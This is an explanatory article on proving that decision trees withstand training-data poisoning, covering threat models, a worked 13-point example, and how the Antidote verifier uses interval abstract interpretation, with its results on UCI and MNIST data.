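# Proving that decision trees and tree ensembles withstand data poisoning

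## How decision trees learn and what a poisoning certificate states

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a model's training data to change what the trained model predicts. The attacker may add false records, remove or alter genuine ones, or change only the labels the model learns from. Attackers have an opportunity wherever training data comes from crowdworkers or public repositories, because outsiders then supply part of it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first such attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data so that the resulting model approves the loan.

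A defender can try to find and remove the bad records, but *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that such heuristic defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. A certificate is instead a proof that a stated property holds for every training set that a bounded amount of manipulation could produce. The defender need not know which records are bad, or whether any are.

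Decision trees, and the forests and boosted ensembles built from them, are still commonly used for tabular data in fields such as healthcare and finance. They are also simple enough that a reader can follow a proof about them by hand. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) introduced the first sound method for proving that a tree's prediction withstands poisoning. Its small worked example shows both how a tree learns and what there is to prove.

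### How a tree learns

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the income at most 30,000?". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Training a tree means choosing its tests. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several notions of "best", so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Practical learners therefore work greedily, as *Decision Trees* in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn explains. They pick the best single test for the data at hand, split the data by the answer, and repeat the process on each part without revisiting earlier choices.

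To rank the candidate tests, the learner needs a measure of how mixed a group of records is. A common one is Gini impurity. If pᵢ is the share of records in a group S that carry label i, then

imp(S) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This is the chance that two records drawn at random from S, with replacement, have different labels. It equals 0 when all labels agree and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even mix. A candidate test φ divides the training set T into the records that satisfy it, T_φ, and those that do not, T_¬φ. Its score is the size of each side times the impurity of that side, summed over both:

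score(T, φ) = |T_φ| · imp(T_φ) + |T_¬φ| · imp(T_¬φ).

The learner chooses the test with the lowest score. The scikit-learn version divides the score by the number of records being split, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The learner stops splitting a group when it reaches a preset depth limit, when all the records in the group share a label, or when no test can separate them. The group then becomes a leaf, which predicts the majority label of its training records.

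### Thirteen points

The training set of Drews and colleagues has 13 records with one numerical feature x, which takes each whole-number value from 0 to 4 and from 7 to 14. The records at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black and the other seven are white. The permitted tests have the form x ≤ c for a whole number c, and the depth limit is 1, so the learner chooses exactly one test. Thresholds such as x ≤ 4, x ≤ 5 and x ≤ 6 divide the records in the same way, which leaves twelve different splits. With two classes, a side with w white and b black records contributes 2wb/(w + b) to the score.

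| Split | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 white, 1 black | 7 white, 5 black | 5.83 |
| x ≤ 1 | 1 white, 1 black | 6 white, 5 black | 6.45 |
| x ≤ 2 | 2 white, 1 black | 5 white, 5 black | 6.33 |
| x ≤ 3 | 3 white, 1 black | 4 white, 5 black | 5.94 |
| x ≤ 4 | 3 white, 2 black | 4 white, 4 black | 6.40 |
| x ≤ 7 | 4 white, 2 black | 3 white, 4 black | 6.10 |
| x ≤ 8 | 5 white, 2 black | 2 white, 4 black | 5.52 |
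| x ≤ 9 | 6 white, 2 black | 1 white, 4 black | 4.60 |
| **x ≤ 10** | 7 white, 2 black | 0 white, 4 black | **3.11** |
| x ≤ 11 | 7 white, 3 black | 0 white, 3 black | 4.20 |
| x ≤ 12 | 7 white, 4 black | 0 white, 2 black | 5.09 |
| x ≤ 13 | 7 white, 5 black | 0 white, 1 black | 5.83 |

The winning split is x ≤ 10. Its left side has nine records and an impurity of 2 · (7/9) · (2/9) ≈ 0.346, which adds 9 · 0.346 ≈ 3.11 to the score. Its right side is pure and adds nothing. The runner-up, x ≤ 11, scores 10 · 0.42 = 4.2. Drews and colleagues print 3.2 for that split, and the version of *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* in *Communications of the ACM* repeats the figure, but their formula gives 4.2. The error doesn't change which split wins, but it makes the two scores look much closer than they are.

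The finished tree labels any input up to 10 white, since 7/9 of the records in that leaf are white, and any input above 10 black, since all four records in that leaf are black. For example, it labels an input of 5 white and an input of 18 black.

With a depth limit of 2, the learner would next divide the left side. The best test there is x ≤ 0, with a score of 1.75, which separates the single black record at 0 from the rest. The tree now labels an input of 0 black because of one training record. If that record is deleted and the tree is retrained, the second test moves to x ≤ 4, whose left side holds three white records and one black, so the same input is labelled white. This instability is typical of decision trees, and an attacker can exploit it. The scikit-learn documentation warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

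Averaging many trees removes some of a single tree's sensitivity to changes in the training data. In a random forest, the learner draws a fresh sample of the training records, with replacement, for each tree and trains the trees independently. The forest then averages the trees' predictions, as in scikit-learn, or takes their majority vote. Boosting trains its trees in sequence. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, each new tree in gradient boosting learns to correct the errors that the sum of the earlier trees still makes, so a changed label can affect every later tree. A boosted classifier adds up the numbers its trees output and converts the total into a class.

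### What there is to prove

Write L for the learning algorithm, L(T) for the model it produces from a training set T, and L(T)(x) for that model's prediction on an input x. The perturbed set Δ(T) is the collection of all training sets that the assumed manipulation allows, given the training set in hand. It contains T itself, since there may have been no attack. Its extent depends on the budget n, the largest number of training records that the attacker could have changed. The prediction for x is pointwise robust if

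L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

Robustness is defined for one input at a time. The depth-2 tree, for example, is robust on 18 but fragile on 0. A robust prediction can also be wrong. The depth-1 tree predicts white for an input of 0, and removing any two records does not change this, but the training record at 0 is black, so the prediction is wrong according to that record. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model predicts correctly and that a verifier has proved robust up to a given budget.

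The definition also assumes that L is deterministic, so the same data always yield the same model. Greedy tree learning is deterministic except when equally good splits or labels tie, and Drews and colleagues handle this by allowing for every way the tie could be broken. Random forest training is deterministic only if someone fixes the random draws in advance. Otherwise, the guarantee has to be about probabilities.

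### Added, missing and mislabelled records

The guarantee depends on which datasets Δ(T) contains. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) defines three basic cases. These are meant to cover biased data as much as malicious data, and the mathematics is the same for both.

If up to n records in T are fakes that an attacker added, the clean training set is T with those records taken out. Nobody knows which they are, so the proof has to cover every way of removing up to n records:

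FAKEₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T ∖ T′| ≤ n}.

Drews and colleagues use this same set under the name Δₙ(T). If instead up to n genuine records never reached T, because someone deleted them or a survey skipped a neighbourhood, the complete training set is T with up to n unknown records put in:

MISSₙ(T) = {T′ ⊇ T : |T′ ∖ T| ≤ n}.

If up to n labels in T are wrong, the true training set has the same inputs as T and differs from it in at most n labels. Meyer and colleagues call the set of all such training sets FLIPₙ(T). The corresponding attack is called label flipping.

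Defending against an attack that *adds* records requires a proof about *removing* them, because the defender has the data after the attack and must reason back to what came before. Each set in Δₙ(T) is one the attacker could have started from. A proof over Δₙ(T) therefore establishes that if up to n contributors added malicious records to this training set, those records did not change this prediction.

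A removal proof does not show that the prediction will stay the same after the next n contributions. Someone who has clean data now but worries about later additions needs a proof that covers larger training sets, which is the same as the MISS case. Otherwise, they have to wait for the new data and run the removal proof on the enlarged set.

The 13 points show how much these guarantees can differ. The depth-2 tree's prediction for an input of 18 is robust for a removal budget of 2, but adding one record or flipping one label can change it. If any two records are removed, the best first test still separates 10 from 11. The right side keeps at least two records, all black, so training stops there and 18 stays black. If one white record is added at 18 instead, the first test is still x ≤ 10, but the right side is now mixed. The second test separates the new record from the four black ones, so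 the tree classifies 18 as white. Changing the label of the existing record at 14 from black to white has the same effect.

Work on other models classifies attacks slightly differently. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a framework for models that learn by gradient descent, distinguishes removal of records, replacement with arbitrary ones, and bounded modification, in which the attacker may change up to n records by a limited amount. A budget of n therefore means different things in different papers, and n alone is not enough to compare two certificates.

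### Why nobody can simply try them all

The obvious way to prove robustness is to train a tree on every set in Δₙ(T) and compare the predictions. This is feasible for up to two removals from 13 points, which give 92 training sets: one with nothing removed, 13 with one record removed and 78 with two. For an input of 5 and the depth-1 tree, the best test separates 10 from 11 in every set, and the left side always has at least five white records and at most two black. All 92 trees therefore label 5 white, which proves that the prediction is robust to removing up to two records.

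With 1,000 records and a budget of ten, there are about 10²³ possible training sets. A machine that trained a million trees per second would need billions of years to train one on each. For flipped labels, Meyer and colleagues count more than 10²³ possibilities when up to 1% of 1,000 records may have wrongly received a negative label. For missing records, a feature that can take any real value makes MISSₙ(T) infinite even for n = 1, so it cannot be fully enumerated.

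Drews and colleagues avoid listing every possible training set by using abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a compact description of many inputs at once, so that the result covers every possible output. Here the program is the tree learner and its input is a training set. This is workable because the learner needs only counts (how many records fall on each side of a split, and how many have each label), and one can bound a count without listing the training sets that produce it.

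### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a prediction robust when it is not, and *complete* if it proves every robust prediction. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound, and one that always answers "robust" is complete. Enumeration is both sound and complete when the perturbed set is finite and small enough to work through. The method of Drews and colleagues is sound, but it is incomplete because it uses a bound, which is looser than a full list. If it answers "robust", the prediction is proven robust, but if it fails to prove robustness, the prediction may still be robust.

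The same distinction applies to the largest budget at which a prediction still holds, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues, writing about label flips, call the certified radius. An ordinary pointwise certificate gives a lower bound on that radius, and an exact certificate gives the radius itself. For the depth-1 tree and an input of 18, with removals as the threat, the true radius is 2. Removing the three records at 12, 13 and 14 makes x ≤ 0 tie with x ≤ 10 at 3.11, and if the tie is broken in favor of x ≤ 0, the input lands among seven white records and two black, which changes the prediction. A verifier that proves robustness for one removal but cannot prove it for two is sound but somewhat weak, and one that reports a radius of 3 is unsound.

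Complete verification tends to require a lot of computation. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the exact robustness of a prediction is NP-complete even for models as simple as linear classifiers. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) built the first sound and complete verifier for models that learn by gradient descent. They encode the attack, every training step and the final test in one optimisation problem, and they certified small linear models exactly. Special structure can reduce the computation needed for exact certification. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, for example, compute exact certificates against label flips in polynomial time for neural networks in the limit of infinite width. For a large dataset and an ordinary learner, a sound but incomplete verifier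 is usually the realistic option, and its practical value depends on how often it fails to reach a conclusion.

### Changing the learner, or the input

Drews and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues take an existing tree algorithm and, without changing it, ask which of its predictions they can prove robust. If the algorithm's prediction on some input is fragile, no verifier can prove it robust. The other approach is to change the learner so that robustness is easy to prove. The best-known defence of this type splits the training data into separate parts, trains one submodel on each, and lets the submodels vote. Altering one record can then affect only one vote, however the submodels work, so a wide enough voting margin proves that the prediction is robust.

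That guarantee covers only the new ensemble, not a single model trained on all the data. The ensemble may also be less accurate, since each submodel sees fewer records, and Meyer and colleagues object that such defences give up the readability for which people choose decision trees. A high certified accuracy for a voting ensemble is not directly comparable with a lower one for a plain tree, because the two kinds of proof establish different things.

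All of this concerns attacks on training. Vassilev and colleagues separate these from evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to an already trained model, for instance by adjusting a few figures on an application form. Verifying that a fixed forest withstands such changes is a separate problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is NP-hard in general for the usual distance-based attackers, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) measures the running times of exact solvers. Those solvers check trees that are already trained, whereas a poisoning certificate has to account for every tree the learner might have produced.

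## Antidote: training a tree on every possible dataset at once

Drews and colleagues built their method into a tool called Antidote, presented in June 2020 at PLDI, a programming languages conference. A user gives Antidote a training set T, a budget n and one input. Antidote runs the tree learner once, on a compact description of all the datasets in Δₙ(T), and works out which labels the resulting trees could give that input. If only one label is possible, Antidote returns it with a proof of robustness. If more than one may be possible, it returns "don't know".

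### Growing only the path that one input takes

A set of trees is awkward to compute with, but a single input follows only one path through a tree, and the other branches do not affect its label. Drews and colleagues therefore rewrite the learner to grow only that path, and call the result DTrace. DTrace chooses tests and stops by the same rules as an ordinary greedy learner, but after each split it keeps only the records that have the same test result as the input. When it stops, it returns the majority label of the remaining records, which is the label the full tree would give.

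Given the 13 points, an input of 18 and a depth limit of 1, DTrace picks the split x ≤ 10 and keeps only the four black points above 10. It never computes what the left side of the tree predicts.

The label DTrace returns depends only on the group of records left at the end, so a verifier can ignore each test once it has applied it. It only has to track which groups the input could end up in across all the datasets in Δₙ(T).

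### One pair for many datasets

Antidote describes a collection of possible groups with a pair ⟨T, n⟩, where T is a set of records and n is a number. The pair stands for every subset of T that lacks at most n of T's records, which is exactly Δₙ(T), so at the start it includes all the datasets that the threat allows and no others. One of the datasets that Drews and colleagues use has 13,007 images of handwritten digits, and for a budget of 50 the pair ⟨T, 50⟩ stands for about 10¹⁴¹ training sets. Antidote never writes them out; every operation takes a pair and produces another pair or a range of numbers.

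At some points Antidote has two pairs and needs a single one that covers both. It then uses an operation called a join:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, n′⟩, where n′ = max(|T₁ ∖ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁).

This works because we can turn the union T₁ ∪ T₂ into any dataset that the first pair describes by removing the records that are only in T₂, which leaves T₁, and then removing at most n₁ more. That takes at most |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁ removals. The same argument for the second pair gives the other term, and the larger of the two terms is a budget that covers both pairs.

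For example, let the first pair be ⟨{a, b}, 2⟩ and the second ⟨{a, b, c}, 2⟩. The union is {a, b, c}. The first pair needs a budget of 1 + 2 = 3, because c must be removed to get back to {a, b}, and the second needs 0 + 2 = 2. The join is therefore ⟨{a, b, c}, 3⟩. This join adds no datasets, since the two pairs together already describe all eight subsets of {a, b, c}. Often, though, the join describes many datasets that neither pair did. The method is still sound, because a proof that covers the extra datasets also covers the original ones, but the extra datasets can make a robust prediction impossible to prove.

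### Scores as ranges

To follow DTrace, Antidote needs a version of each of the learner's calculations that works on pairs. The simplest is the division of a group by a test φ. If at most n records are missing from T, then at most n are missing from the part of T that satisfies φ, and no more than that part contains. So the result is

⟨T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)⟩.

Applying x ≤ 10 to ⟨T, 2⟩ on the 13 points gives the nine records from 0 to 10, with a budget of 2. The other side also gets a budget of 2, because both removals could have fallen on either side. However, the two sides could not have lost two records each, and the two new pairs do not preserve this limit.

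Antidote next computes the proportion of each label in a group. Because records may be missing, it stores each proportion as an interval [l, u], meaning every number from l to u. If c of the records in T carry label i, the simplest formula in the paper divides the possible counts, [max(0, c − n), c], by the possible sizes, [|T| − n, |T|]. For the left side of the 13-point tree, with seven white and two black records and a budget of 2, this gives [5/9, 1] for white and [0, 2/7] for black. The 5/9 is lower than the true minimum of 5/7 because it combines a count of five white records, possible only if two are removed, with a total of nine, possible only if none are.

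Drews and colleagues use the simple formula to explain the method, but Antidote itself computes the exact range. The proportion of label i is lowest when all n missing records carried that label and highest when none did, as far as the counts allow. This gives

[max(0, c − n) / (|T| − n), min(c, |T| − n) / (|T| − n)].

For the same group, the result is [5/7, 1] for white and still [0, 2/7] for black. If the budget is as large as the group, every record might be missing, so Antidote uses [0, 1].

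Antidote computes impurity and score with the same formulas as before, but uses intervals in place of numbers. Each class proportion is now an interval, and so is the size of a group, [|T| − n, |T|]. Subtracting [l, u] from 1 gives [1 − u, 1 − l]. The product of two intervals of non-negative numbers runs from the product of their lower ends to the product of their upper ends, and sums work the same way. The resulting interval for a test's score contains every score the test could get on a dataset in the description, and usually other values too.

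### Which tests could win

Antidote computes an interval for each test instead of a single score. The intervals may overlap, so they often don't determine which test is best, and different datasets in the description may also have different best tests. Antidote therefore keeps a set of tests that includes every one that could be best.

Antidote compares each test's interval with B, the lowest upper end of any interval. The test with that upper end scores at most B on every dataset in the description. The winner on each dataset scores no higher than this test, so the winner also scores at most B. A test whose interval lies entirely above B therefore cannot win on any dataset, and Antidote discards it. It keeps every other test, including some that may never win, because the intervals alone cannot rule them out. If it discarded a test that did win on some dataset, it would leave out a tree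 that the learner could have built, and it might declare a prediction robust when it is not.

A learner considers a test only if at least one record falls on each side. On the 13 points, x ≤ 0 has a single record on its left, so the learner won't consider that test once the record is removed. If Antidote computed B from such a test, B could be too low for the datasets on which the test is unavailable, and Antidote could discard the test the learner would choose. Antidote therefore computes B only from tests that divide every dataset in the description, though it can still keep a test that divides only some of them. If no test divides every dataset, it keeps all tests that divide at least one, along with the possibility that the learner finds no usable test and stops.

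Antidote applies each surviving test to the input, keeps the data on the input's side of the split, and joins the resulting pairs into one. It then moves to the next level of the tree.

The learner's other reason to stop is that all the records in a group have the same label. This may be true of only some of the datasets in a pair, so for each label, Antidote checks whether the budget is large enough to remove every record with a different label. The left side of the 13-point tree has seven white records and two black ones. With a budget of 2, it could be all white, but removing the two black records would leave the seven white ones with a budget of 0. It could not be all black, because that would take seven removals. Antidote therefore has to allow for both a learner that stops here with seven white records and one that keeps splitting. For the second case, it passes on the original pair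 with the all-white dataset still included. This is sound but slightly loose.

### From single steps to a proof

Each of these operations is sound, in the sense that its result covers everything the learner could produce from any dataset in the description. For most of them the proof is a few lines long. Running the operations one after another therefore gives a result that is sound as well, and this is the main theorem of Drews and colleagues. Suppose that DTrace, run on a dataset T′ in Δₙ(T), finishes with the group G′, and that Antidote, run on ⟨T, n⟩ with the same input, finishes with the pair ⟨G, m⟩. Then

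G′ ∈ Δₘ(G).

Whichever dataset the attacker started from, the group of records that decides the label is among those Antidote's final pair describes.

All that remains is to check whether every such group has the same majority. Antidote computes the interval of possible proportions for each label in ⟨G, m⟩. If there is a label i whose lower end is above the upper end of every other label,

lᵢ > uⱼ for every j ≠ i,

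then label i has the majority in every possible final group, and the prediction is robust. The inequality is strict because the learner may break a tie either way. If two intervals touch, a tie may be possible, and Antidote cannot conclude anything.

This last check is the easy part on the 13 points. If the learner always picked x ≤ 10, then with a budget of 2, an input of 5 would reach a group that is at least 5/7 white and at most 2/7 black, so the tree would predict white. Drews and colleagues use this calculation to introduce their method. The difficult part is using the interval scores to establish that x ≤ 10 is always a best split.

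### A robust prediction that Antidote cannot prove

The paper does not work out the interval scores for its example. The figures below come from applying its formulas to the 13 points, with the exact class proportions that Antidote uses, an input of 5, a depth limit of 1 and a budget of one removal.

The split x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black records on the left. With one record missing, the white proportion is between 6/8 and 7/8 and the black proportion is between 1/8 and 2/8. The impurity is the sum of the products for white and black. Each product is [0.75, 0.875] · [0.125, 0.25], or about [0.094, 0.219], so the total is [0.1875, 0.4375]. Multiplying by the size, [8, 9], gives [1.5, 3.94]. The right side has only black records, so its impurity is 0 whatever is missing. The score of x ≤ 10 is therefore [1.5, 3.94].

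For x ≤ 4, the left side has three white and two black records. Its impurity is [0.25, 0.75] and its size is [4, 5], so their product is [1, 3.75]. The right side has four records of each colour. Its impurity is about [0.367, 0.653] and its size is [7, 8], so their product is about [2.57, 5.22]. The two products add up to about [3.57, 8.97].

The lower end of the second interval, 3.57, is below the upper end of the first, 3.94, so Antidote has to keep x ≤ 4 as a possible winner. The table gives the same calculation for all twelve splits, next to each split's actual range of scores across the 14 possible datasets, excluding any dataset that the test does not divide.

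| Split | True range of scores | Antidote's interval | Kept? | Group that input 5 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 5.09 to 5.83 | 4.36 to 8.94 | no | |
| x ≤ 1 | 5.45 to 6.45 | 4.00 to 10.60 | no | |
| x ≤ 2 | 5.00 to 6.33 | 3.56 to 9.17 | yes | 5 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 3 | 4.44 to 5.94 | 3.00 to 8.29 | yes | 4 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 4 | 5.50 to 6.40 | 3.57 to 8.97 | yes | 4 white, 4 black |
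| x ≤ 7 | 5.03 to 6.10 | 3.20 to 8.51 | yes | 4 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 8 | 4.33 to 5.52 | 2.53 to 7.73 | yes | 5 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 9 | 3.00 to 4.60 | 1.43 to 6.42 | yes | 6 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 10 | 1.75 to 3.11 | 1.50 to 3.94 | yes | 7 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 11 | 3.11 to 4.20 | 2.67 to 5.19 | yes | 7 white, 3 black |
| x ≤ 12 | 4.20 to 5.09 | 3.60 to 6.16 | yes | 7 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 13 | 5.09 to 5.83 | 4.36 to 8.94 | no | |

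Nine of the twelve splits remain. Under x ≤ 4, an input of 5 goes to the right, into a group of four white and four black records. With one record missing, the proportion of each colour is anywhere from 3/7 to 4/7. Neither colour's interval lies above the other's, so the proof fails. Under x ≤ 3, the group has a black majority even with no records missing.

The prediction is still robust, because the 14 datasets are among the 92 whose trees all label 5 white. Antidote cannot prove robustness for one removal, even though enumeration proved it for two.

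The true ranges of the two splits do not overlap, since x ≤ 10 never scores above 3.11 and x ≤ 4 never scores below 5.5. The overlap comes entirely from the interval arithmetic, which treats dependent quantities as independent. The upper end for x ≤ 10 is 9 · 2 · (7/8) · (2/8). A size of 9 means that no record is missing, but the eighths in the proportions mean that one is. Size and impurity both depend on the same missing record, but the formula uses the worst value of each separately. The impurity calculation is also inconsistent in itself, because it counts seven white and two black records out of a total of eight. The same error gives the left side of x ≤ 4 an impurity of up to 0.75, although the impurity of two classes can never exceed 0.5.

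The lower ends are too low for similar reasons. For x ≤ 4, the left side contributes 4 · 2 · (2/4) · (1/4) = 1, which counts two white records and one black, one fewer of each than in the original data. The right side contributes 7 · 2 · (3/7) · (3/7) ≈ 2.57, which also counts one fewer of each. The lower end of the score is therefore computed as if four records were missing, although the budget is one.

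Correcting only the link between size and impurity would barely separate the two splits, since the upper end for x ≤ 10 would be 3.5 and the lower end for x ≤ 4 would be 3.57. But x ≤ 3, with a lower end of 3, would remain a candidate and block the proof. The proof would succeed if it used the true range of scores for every split. The lowest upper end would then be 3.11, and only x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 would have a lower end that small. All three send an input of 5 to a group with a large white majority.

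The true range is not hard to compute when there are two classes. A split's score depends on only four counts, the numbers of white and black records on each side. Removing a record never increases the score, since each side contributes 2wb/(w + b), which grows with both w and b. So the score is highest with nothing removed, and finding the lowest means trying every way of dividing n removals among the four counts. For a budget of 10, there are at most 286 ways. Drews and colleagues acknowledge that many of their operations could be tighter. They chose the direct translation into interval arithmetic because it makes the method easier to check and program, and they note that other descriptions of sets of numbers could replace intervals. Meyer and colleagues kept the interval scores in their 2021 extension of Antidote and listed a richer alternative to intervals as future work.

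A budget of one removal from 13 records is a harsh test, because it is almost 8% of the data. If the dataset grows and the budget stays the same, the intervals get relatively narrower. Suppose there are two records at each of the 13 values, with the same colours as before, and the budget is still one removal. The lower end for x ≤ 4 is now 9.87, which is above the upper end of 6.98 for x ≤ 10, so Antidote discards x ≤ 4. The only splits left are x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11, with lower ends of 5.96, 4.59 and 6.84. Joining their groups gives 14 white and six black records with a budget of 5. White then has at least 9/15 of the records and black at most 6/15, so Antidote proves the prediction robust. The method is therefore better suited to datasets with thousands of records and a small percentage of poisoning than to examples small enough to check by hand.

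### What a join throws away

Deeper trees add a second source of imprecision. After each split, Antidote joins the groups that the surviving tests produce, and those groups may have little in common.

Drews and colleagues illustrate this with nine records between 0 and 10, a budget of 1 and an input of 4. In their example, two tests have survived, x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4. The first sends the input right, to the five records at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The second sends it left, to the five at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each group has a budget of 1. The groups share only the record at 4, so their union is the original nine records. Reducing the union to either group removes four records, and the group's own budget allows one more removal, so the union's budget is 5.

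The split has therefore achieved nothing, and the budget has grown from 1 to 5. Before the join, the two pairs together described 12 possible groups, namely the two full groups of five and the ten formed by removing one record from either. The joined pair describes 382, including sets such as {0, 1, 9, 10} that no single test could produce. At the next level of the tree, Antidote would have to pick a best split while allowing for five missing records out of nine, and nearly every test would remain a candidate.

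The 13 points show the same effect after a single split. Besides the nine surviving splits in the table, there are the thresholds 5 and 6. These divide the training data just as x ≤ 4 does, but they send an input of 5 to the left, to three white and two black records. Together, the groups that the input might reach cover all 13 records, and the smallest has five. Reducing the 13 records to the smallest group takes eight removals, and one more record may be missing, so the join is ⟨T, 9⟩. With nine of the 13 records in doubt, the white proportion could be anything from 0 to 1.

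As a remedy, Drews and colleagues propose a *disjunctive* version of Antidote that doesn't join pairs. Its description is a list of pairs, which stands for every dataset that at least one of them describes. Where the original version joins two pairs into one, the disjunctive version keeps both on the list and carries out every later operation on each pair separately. A prediction is robust if the same label wins in all the final pairs.

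In the example with nine records, the disjunctive version keeps two pairs with a budget of 1 each, so it still describes exactly 12 groups. It is never less precise than the joined version, because the join includes every dataset on its list.

The 13-point proof still fails with the disjunctive version, which finishes with ten different pairs for an input of 5. White wins clearly in the six from x ≤ 7 to x ≤ 12, but a tie or a black majority is possible in the other four. Those four come from splits that no real dataset would choose, and keeping them separate doesn't remove them. Avoiding joins helps when the surviving tests are right but their groups differ. If too many tests survive, tighter scores help.

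The longer list takes more time and memory. Each surviving test adds a pair, and each pair can have several surviving tests at the next level, so the list can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. A larger budget makes this worse, because wider intervals let more tests survive. In one comparison by Drews and colleagues, the disjunctive version proved more than three times as many predictions as the joined one but used about eleven times the memory. They suggest that a future tool could keep some pairs separate and join others, which would put it between the two versions in precision and in the time and memory it needs.

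### Thresholds that depend on the data

So far the list of possible tests has been fixed in advance, as with whole-number thresholds on the 13 points. For real-valued features, such as income or temperature, a learner usually computes its thresholds from the data. The learner that Drews and colleagues analyse sorts each feature's values and puts a threshold halfway between each value and the next. On the 13 points this gives 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and so on, up to 13.5.

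Removing a record can therefore change which tests exist as well as their scores. If the record at 4 is missing, 3 and 7 become neighbours, and the learner considers a new threshold of 5. A verifier has to allow for every pair of values that could become neighbours. With a budget of n, there are about (n + 1) · |T| thresholds for each feature in the worst case. On the 13 points, a budget of 1 raises the number from 12 to 23. For a dataset with thousands of records and hundreds of features, the list would be very long.

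Antidote avoids this by treating a range of thresholds as one test. For each pair of neighbouring values a and b in the training set, it uses a test of the form x ≤ [a, b), which stands for every threshold from a up to but not including b. A threshold that appears only after some records are removed still falls within one of these ranges. The new threshold of 5, for instance, is in [4, 7). The number of tests is therefore the same as in ordinary training, whatever the budget.

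A test of this kind is true for an input of *a* or less and false for an input of *b* or more. For anything in between, the answer is "maybe" because it depends on the exact threshold, so Antidote has to consider both sides of the split.

This loses some precision for inputs that fall in a gap in the data. For example, the threshold between 4 and 7 is 5.5 with nothing removed, 5 if the record at 4 is missing, and 6 if the record at 7 is missing. An input of 5 goes left in all three cases. But the test x ≤ [4, 7) also includes a threshold of 4.2, which would send the input right, so Antidote follows both branches.

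The formula for dividing the data is also loose. Antidote finds the records that satisfy x ≤ [a, b) by joining the group for x ≤ a with the group for x ≤ b. For [4, 7) and a budget of 1, this gives the six records from 0 to 7 with a budget of 2. No threshold below 7 would include the record at 7, so the original five records with a budget of 1 would have been enough.

Drews and colleagues also prove that using ranges keeps the method sound. The rule for discarding tests relies on B, the lowest upper end, so a test that no real learner would consider could have pushed B too low and eliminated the real winner. But each range contains at least one threshold that the learner would consider on some dataset in the description, and the winner on any dataset scores no worse than a threshold from the range that sets B. The winner's range therefore always reaches down to B, and Antidote keeps it.

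## What Antidote proved on five datasets

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets, with trees of depth 1 to 4. Three come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection. Iris has measurements of flowers from three species. Mammographic Masses and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer are used to predict whether a tumour is cancerous. The other two datasets are versions of the same images of handwritten 1s and 7s from the MNIST collection. In the real-valued version, each of an image's 784 pixels has a brightness from 0 to 255. In the binary version, a pixel is 1 if its brightness is at least 128 and 0 otherwise.

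| Dataset | Training records | Features | Accuracy at depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 4 | 20.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Mammographic Masses | 664 | 5 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 456 | 30 | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| MNIST 1 and 7, binary | 13,007 | 784 | 95.7% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| MNIST 1 and 7, real-valued | 13,007 | 784 | 95.6% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |

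The accuracies matter because a model that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. All of these trees except the Iris tree at depth 1 are accurate enough for a proof of their robustness to be useful.

For the UCI datasets, Drews and colleagues held back a random fifth of the records as test inputs. MNIST has 2,163 test images of ones and sevens. The accuracies in the table use all of them, but the robustness experiments use a random sample of 100 because Antidote is slow.

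For each dataset and depth, the search starts with a budget of one removal and tries every test input. It then repeatedly doubles the budget, each time keeping only the inputs that Antidote has just proved robust. When every remaining input fails, a binary search between the last two budgets looks for one at which some proofs still succeed. An attempt fails if the final intervals overlap, if it exhausts the machine's 160 GB of memory, or if it takes more than an hour. The joined and disjunctive versions of Antidote are each tested this way, and the headline results count an input as proved if either version succeeds.

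Because of this design, only the inputs that passed at small budgets are tried at large ones, so the average times at large budgets leave out many of the harder inputs.

### The digits

The main result is for real-valued MNIST at depth 2, where Antidote proved 38 of the 100 digits robust to a budget of 64, about 0.5% of the training set. If an attacker contributed up to 64 of the 13,007 training images, those images did not change the label of any of these 38 digits. The proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets.

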